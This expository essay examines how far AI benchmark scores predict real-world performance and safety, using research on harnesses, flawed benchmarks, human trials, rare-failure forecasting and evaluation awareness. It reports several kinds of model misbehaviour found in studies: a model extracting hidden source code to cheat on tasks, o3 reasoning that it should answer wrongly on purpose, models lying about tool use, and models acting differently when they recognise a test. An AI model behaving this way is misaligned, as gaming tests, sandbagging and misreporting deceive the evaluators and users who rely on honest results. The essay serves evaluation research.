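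OpenAI had already tested how much the harness matters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when they let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. They want evaluators to use these settings because OpenAI's own products do.

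OpenAI gains from higher scores, but the argument is sound for anyone predicting how those products will perform. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which is also reasonable. The two harnesses support different inferences, and neither gives the model's true score. A health service that uses a model on its website should ask whether the developer tested it with the same memory settings, because a model that loses the start of a long conversation could miss a patient's allergy.

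The result can also depend on what the evaluator counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

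METR normally counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The low figure is relevant to an employer who wants work done within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. In the highest figure, finding an answer counts the same as doing the work, so it is a poor guide to how the model would handle a long task whose answer isn't stored anywhere.

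### Broken and leaked questions

All of this assumes that the questions are sound. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used as a standard measure of progress for about 18 months. Software tests decide whether a model's solution passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

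That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer who solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would therefore score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. The engineers examined only problems that were difficult for o3, so the rest of the set may contain flaws too.

Models could solve problems with such flaws if they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also questioned three models from different companies about the problems, and each could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for at least some of them. High scores therefore partly reflected exposure to the test.

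OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. This is possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete work.

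Flaws in a benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the full records of AI systems serving simulated airline customers in the τ-Bench Airline benchmark. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused one measure, the share of tasks a system completes in all of five attempts, to understate the leading systems' performance by nearly 50%. No one could have seen this from a pass rate alone, and the health service can't tell from its 90% whether leaked questions have raised the figure more than faulty answer keys have lowered it.

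### How much validation to ask for

If people had to prove every condition before using a score, they could use hardly any. The health service still has to choose a model, and without benchmarks it would rely on sales demonstrations and reputation, which nobody has validated either. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every item on their own checklist. Freiesleben and Zezulka say their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and that validity comes in degrees. Desai and colleagues want safety tests for AI systems to improve, and worry that people could use their findings to argue against such testing.

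An example shows how far this reply holds. Suppose half the available models are safe enough for patients, and that 90% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones would pass the medical examination. A model that fails then has a 17% chance of being safe, and one that passes has a 64% chance. The health service can reasonably drop the models that fail and study the others further. If it needs to be 95% sure that a model is safe before letting it advise patients unsupervised, a 64% chance is far too low.

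The same score does harm if the health service misjudges what it means. If the service believed that only 2% of unsafe models could pass, it would think a model that passed had a 98% chance of being safe, and would put the model online. Without a score, it would have known it needed more evidence. So the reply justifies using a poorly validated score only for decisions that would still be right if the score were much less informative than it seems.

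METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern. METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, but it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. METR needed only a rough idea of the model's ability to reach that conclusion. The conclusion also depends partly on those benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

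The health service doesn't need to validate everything equally well. Another 1,000 examination questions would reduce the margin of error from about 1.9 points to 1.3, which would hardly affect its decision. It would do better to put the same effort into watching people describe their own symptoms to the model, because that tests whether the model's ability to answer examiners carries over to advising patients.

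## What happened when scores were compared with real use

The health service in the previous section would learn more by watching people describe their symptoms to a model than by asking the model more examination questions. Researchers have run experiments of this kind in medicine, laboratory biology and software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and in the real world, and concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. The experiments mostly support this conclusion, but the gaps have different causes, and some of the results are less certain than they look.

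### Asking a model about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered.

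The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each used a different language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

Test results suggested that the models would help. They usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, on medical licensing questions about the same conditions. When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time.

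People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right response about as often as the control group did. The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group named one.

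The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

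Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

If people always did 40 points worse than the model's examination score, the health service could correct for the gap by subtracting 40. To check for such a pattern, Bean and colleagues matched 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions, to the ten scenarios. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some of this scatter is probably chance, because an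 even split would give each scenario only about 24 questions, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of 16 points.

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient, a cheap substitute that some developers of medical benchmarks use. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

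This experiment is closer to real use than an exam is, but the participants were still imagining an illness they had read about. Someone with chest pain knows more about it than a written paragraph can include, and may be too frightened to describe it well. The experiment included only three models, too few to show whether the best model in tests is also the best for patients. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone, and its users also listed the fewest relevant conditions, so the ranking from the solo tests may have partly held with users.

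Doctors can also gain little from working with AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real clinical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. They don't say how often this happened, and the conclusion depends on the rate. A model that gave unsafe advice once in 1,000 interactions would do so 300 times in 300,000, and might still be safer than the alternative. The study shows that high scores don't rule out unsafe answers, but a score of 90% on an examination already implies some wrong answers.

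### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models have scored higher than human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. These scores led researchers and governments to worry that models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience.

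The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had the companies' safety filters turned off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the results. The staff who judged the participants' work didn't know which group had produced it.

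The main measure of success was whether a person completed three tasks that together represent the central steps in producing a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to the models multiplying them by about 2.6.

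Forecasts made for the trial suggest that the result does not prove the benchmarks misled everyone. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, or about 9 people in one group and 21 in the other. They badly underestimated how hard the work was for both groups. But they expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27/12), and that ratio lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial has not shown that they were wrong about it.

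Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If access to language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They call the benefit modest, which fairly describes the central estimate but not the top of the interval.

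Other measures suggest the models did help. 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

If one step stops nearly everyone, people can improve at almost all the others without many more of them finishing. Suppose novices pass each of a job's three early steps 80% of the time and the last step 10% of the time. About 5.1% will finish. If a model raises the early rates to 90% but doesn't help with the last step, about 7.3% will finish. In a group of 77, that is an increase from about four people to between five and six, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

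Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results might overstate how much models help novices. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. About 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture. But lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main problem, since heavier users of the models were not significantly better at growing cells.

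The models also often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA for participants to assemble. The group with models asked for its first materials sooner than the other group, but was right about equally often. In this task, the benchmark scores may have overstated both what the models could do and what novices could get out of them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

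### Code that passes its tests

On programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a solution only has to pass automated tests, but in a real software project the maintainers also have to accept it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues, which found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass. At that rate, a system that passes on 80% of problems would produce acceptable solutions to about 40%.

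Maintainers reject people's work too, so this result doesn't mean the system is half as good as a human programmer with a score of 80%. A fair comparison needs the rejection rate for human solutions to the same problems. But the result does mean that the benchmark leaves out part of what makes code acceptable. Bengio and colleagues describe another study in which an AI agent's code worked but still needed considerable human effort to fix its documentation, formatting and quality.

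A trial that METR published in 2025 timed experienced developers and found that AI tools slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks, although the developers believed the tools were making them faster. The benchmarks had tested models working alone, whereas these developers also had to explain each task, read what the model wrote and correct it. Companies that judge an AI tool by asking staff whether it helps may be similarly misled.

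The trial tested tools from early 2025, and its result doesn't apply to all programming, even from that period. Bengio and colleagues report other studies in which developers finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster with AI. They also cite large studies of customer service, consulting and professional writing that found measurable productivity gains that varied between tasks and groups of workers.

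These gains are the best evidence here that capable models are useful at work, but they don't show that benchmark scores predicted the gains. To test that, researchers would have to give workers many models with different scores and check whether the higher-scoring models saved more time. Trials with people are expensive, and the ones described here each involve a few models at most. They can show that users did not often succeed with a high-scoring model, but they provide little evidence about whether higher-scoring models are generally more useful.

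### A contest with hidden tasks

A buyer who only has to choose between systems could manage with scores that are too high, as long as they rank the systems correctly. A contest can test the ranking more cheaply than a trial can, because many teams enter and the organisers can score every entry twice.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents did maintenance work on industrial equipment, such as diagnosing faults in cooling machines. Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the teams competed on the software around it. One track tested how well an entry planned the work, and the other tested how well it carried out a given plan. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios, then scored each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving kinds of equipment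 the teams had not seen.

Of the 149 registered teams, only 20 had a planning entry to compare and only 13 had an execution entry. In planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69. With that correlation, about three in four pairs of teams would keep their order if the scores roughly follow bell curves. In execution, the correlation was −0.13, which would mean that the public ranking was no use for predicting the hidden one.

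The second figure shows little by itself. With 13 teams, its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or moderately positive. The scores were also very coarse. With 11 scenarios, each was worth about 9 points, and a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 29 points. The 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader in execution fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, a drop of only three scenarios, from eight successes to five.

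Scores this noisy would hide even a perfect relationship. Suppose the teams' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck with particular scenarios adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points to each score. Even if the hidden scenarios tested exactly the same ability as the public ones, the expected correlation would be only

10² / (10² + 15²) ≈ 0.31

With 13 teams, a correlation of −0.13 or lower would then occur about 8% of the time. Teams that face the same scenarios share some of their luck, so these numbers may overstate the noise, but they show that a small contest provides little evidence.

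The planning result is better supported. The teams kept some of their ranking order, but their average score fell from 54.0% to 42.7%. The new kinds of equipment may have been harder. Taking each team's best public entry would also have produced a fall, because the best of several attempts usually scores high partly by luck.

The contest's final ranking, which combined public and hidden scores from both tracks, was fragile too. The organisers meant to base 10% of the result on a third measure, a semantic score called t-match. They left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of this scale and the weight given to each track, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

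Even a large contest with precise scores would not have measured how well the agents work in deployment, because the hidden scenarios used the same software environment and scoring as the public ones. No factory operator asked a vague question or overruled the agent, and no machine broke down because of a bad plan. Hidden scenarios can show whether a team has tuned its entry to the public ones and whether the entry can handle unfamiliar equipment, but not whether its maintenance plans would keep a factory running.

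### Ranking systems by how well their results carry over

Dhaval Patel also led *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that leaderboards use predictive validity. The paper defines this as the correlation between systems' ranks on a benchmark and their ranks under new conditions. It suggests three kinds of new conditions: scenarios held back from the same benchmark, a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, and the same tasks with different wording or irrelevant details added.

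A correlation describes a whole set of results, so it can't rank one system above another. The proposal therefore gives each system its own score:

score = a × (average result) − b × (instability of its rank across the new conditions) − c × (spread of its results across scenarios)

The weights a, b and c would be chosen so that the resulting ranking best predicts the ranking under new conditions. A system that does fairly well everywhere could then rank above one with a higher average that does very well on cooling machines but badly on pumps. This makes sense for a buyer with varied equipment, but a factory that owns only cooling machines should still prefer the second system.

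*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is unusually clear about what would count against it. Its supporters would need to find all of the following in a controlled experiment, and they promise to publish the position as refuted if they don't:

- The correlation between the original ranks and the new ones is below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new conditions.
- In at least 10% of random splits of the benchmark, the original top three do not all stay in the new top five.
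- Systems with higher averages tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten under the new method overlaps with the ordinary top ten by less than 0.85.

The commitment is admirable, but two of the conditions are too easy to meet. Changing a single name is enough to meet the one on overlap, which is the number of systems on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of ten share nine names, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The first condition has a worse problem, because noise lowers correlations. In the invented example above, the true order of the teams carried over perfectly, but the expected correlation was still only 0.31. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* counts the contest's −0.13 as partial support for this condition, although it also calls the result "suggestive only". A fair test would first measure how well rankings from two sets of the same kind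 of scenarios agree, and then check whether new conditions lower that agreement further.

The proposal also has the same limitation as the contest. It uses "predictive validity" to mean that one test forecasts another, whereas in educational and workplace testing the term usually means that scores forecast a later outcome, such as job performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that no data yet connect its rankings with results from deployed systems, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many of its alarms are false. Until somebody collects such data, the method can identify systems whose scores are fragile, but it can't show that the others will work in a factory.

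### Why scores and outcomes differ

Some gaps are failures of what Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, because the tasks in use differ from those in the test. In PHMForge, another benchmark for industrial agents described in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% on motors. The pass rate also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer wording of a machine operator. Benchmark makers can reduce such gaps by adding motors and vague requests. They could also ask maintainers to judge a sample of the code that passes automated tests.

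In the medical experiment, the models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people and models failed to exchange the information each had. Adding harder questions would not have solved this problem. Bengio and colleagues cite further research in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well a person and the model would perform together. Developers may be able to narrow this gap by changing the product, for example by making the model ask about missing symptoms before it answers. But they would have to test the change with real people, because simulated patients gave misleading results.

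A single session with real people can also mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases of AI systems in use and found that evaluators often mistake immediate success for lasting ability. A student may finish more exercises with a programming assistant and learn less from them. That matters to a school, which cares about what the student can do without help, but it may not matter to a company that only needs the finished program.

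In other cases the model improves a part of the work that was not limiting the result. If writing code takes 30% of a developer's week, a model that halves the time saves at most 15% of the week, however well it scores. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of agents that browse the web, where pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, limit what the agents can achieve even as their other abilities improve. An evaluator can find such a bottleneck by measuring finished work and recording where each attempt stopped.

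Finally, developers have since replaced all the models tested in these experiments. Newer models may recommend fewer wrong pieces of DNA, which were one of the obstacles in the laboratory trial. In the medical experiment, the models chose the right response only 56% of the time on their own, and a more knowledgeable model could have done better. It would have had little room to improve at naming conditions, so people would get better at that mainly if newer models were also better at drawing out information and making clear which suggestion mattered most.

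Developers release new models faster than researchers can complete trials, so waiting for experiments on current models will not solve this problem. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, and two of the companies had released new models before the sessions ended. A hospital choosing a model today can get the model's benchmark scores immediately, but the evidence about how patients fare will usually come from older models. The hospital has to judge how far that evidence still applies, much as a climate modeller has to judge whether past errors will continue in a warmer world.

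## Predicting rare behaviour and behaviour that changes under testing

People who deploy an AI system also need to predict its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Average scores help least with this. A system that handles 80% of a shop's refund requests properly might send one customer in 100,000 someone else's address. A test could miss this because it is too small or because the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

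### What zero failures can show

Suppose the shop runs its system on 3,000 stored requests, and it never reveals one customer's details to another. If the chance of a leak is p for each request and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, and is smaller for any higher p. The shop can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the leak rate. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

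That bound is not low enough for a busy service, because a leak rate that high would mean about 1,000 leaks in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million requests without a leak. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with that failure rate and a million queries a day would fail once a day on average.

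The bound is a case of the holdout guarantee described earlier, so it holds only if the test requests resemble those the system gets in use. If all 3,000 requests came from honest customers, the bound doesn't cover customers who try to trick the system. Even a change of wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million attempts, so a tester who asked that question 3,000 times would almost certainly see no harmful answer. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 19%.

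Language models also choose their words partly at random, but testers often collect only one answer to each question. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When they collected one answer to each request, using the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

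Another language model judged these answers and may have misjudged some. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. But an automated judge can't measure behaviour much rarer than its own mistakes unless people check what it flags.

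### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how likely a query was to produce a harmful answer. A query with a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing one will usually pass, as will a query with a 1-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to forecast how a model will behave on many more queries than anyone has tested.

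One forecasting method starts by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour in question. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. The method then uses only the highest of these probabilities to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.

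Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes three patterns that such values tend to follow. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under that assumption, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by another quarter:

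| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2.1% | Forecast |

The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). If the assumption is right, a graph of these scores against the logarithm of the number of queries becomes a straight line at the high end. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Small changes in those scores can greatly affect the forecast. If the top probability in the example had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.56% instead of 2.1%.

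The same line gives the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce it. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the Gumbel method on Claude models. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34%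 for the Gumbel method.

Most of these forecasts concerned one fixed sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. A smaller check sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were checked on up to 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 100,000. Those made from a test of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

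An error of that size doesn't matter if the forecast is a thousand times below the highest risk the developer would accept, but it makes a forecast near that limit useless.

The method also makes two assumptions that these checks could not test. One is that users will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, although people who want to misuse a model adapt to its refusals. The other is that the line stays straight. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that nearly always makes the model misbehave, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query. Its ten highest scores would then not reveal the problem, but 100,000 queries would contain about two. The straight line is a choice of equation, like the Freshman's equation for the pond, and fitting it more carefully would not show that the choice was wrong.

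Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with direct estimates of how often a model answers harmfully, and report that these predicted the worst case among unseen queries well. But they seem to have split the reworded requests at random, with 30% for the test and 70% to be predicted. Nearly every unseen query would then have had another rewording of the same request in the test, which makes prediction easier than for new requests.

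### Whether a model recognises a test

All these bounds and forecasts assume that testing a model doesn't change its behaviour. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it, could make that assumption false. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them.

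More trials can't solve this problem. A model might misbehave in 1% of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 99.9% of tests, it would fail to recognise about three in 3,000 trials, and there is a 97% chance that it would behave well in all three. The tester would then put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on a rate that is really 1 in 100. With 30,000 trials, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the bound would be a hundred times too low.

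Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, read its written reasoning for remarks about being in one, or look for a signal in its internal activity. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each transcript, and checked the original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it:

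| Material | Classified as a test | Stated that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows that the tests were easy to tell from real use, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show what it recognised while answering. The detector may also respond mainly to format. When an experiment described in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated a prompt's format from its context, the best open model achieved an AUROC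 of only 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing, and several others that had seemed able to detect tests did no better than chance.

A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found in each an internal signal that distinguished test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the strength of the signal was almost no help in predicting which answers would contain one.

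Developers report the problem in the system cards they publish with new models. Heidari and colleagues cite 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI that discuss evaluation awareness. According to one of Anthropic's cards, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

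A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in ordinary use. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises a test and see if it then behaves differently.

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment in which they edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this changed how often the models took covert actions. In March 2026, OpenAI stated on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

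By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that similar changes to the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on the models' answers. The two groups studied different models and kinds of behaviour, so both could be right.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its apparent awareness of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025 and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Such results are hard to interpret because, as Feng and colleagues explain, the parts of the network that detect a test may also contribute directly to refusing harmful requests. Suppressing those parts would then reduce refusals even if the model's recognition of the test had no influence on its decision.

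Feng and colleagues tested this on the open model QwQ-32B by holding 5,000 of its internal units at the values they usually have when the model isn't writing about tests. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of those remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall disappeared when the researchers preserved the units' direct contribution to refusing. Some of the rest could be due to the model recognising tests without mentioning them, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

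Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better, either. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 reasoning that it would be penalised for doing well on physics questions and should answer wrongly on purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presenting harmful requests as hypothetical roughly doubled the signs of evaluation awareness in models' reasoning. Models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched the other way. The shift towards complying might have nothing to do with awareness, because a hypothetical request can seem less harmful.

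The evidence that models can tell many tests from real use is much stronger than the evidence about how much this changes their behaviour. Testers can't correct a score for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because they don't know how large the effect is for a new model, or always know whether it raises or lowers the score.

### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, try to avoid the problem by making the test as similar to real use as possible. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying details. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies fall into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The rate for each category is used as a forecast of the rate after release,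 which the same graders measure.

GPT-5.2 showed no more awareness of being tested in these simulations than in real use. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

The main trial of the forecasts was GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers revised their method after the release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

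| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

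Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will have them.

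The method looks better when compared with OpenAI's usual test for prohibited content, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Three of the difficult prompts' misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they predicted no change, but the rate in real use changed by factors of 2.5 to 18.

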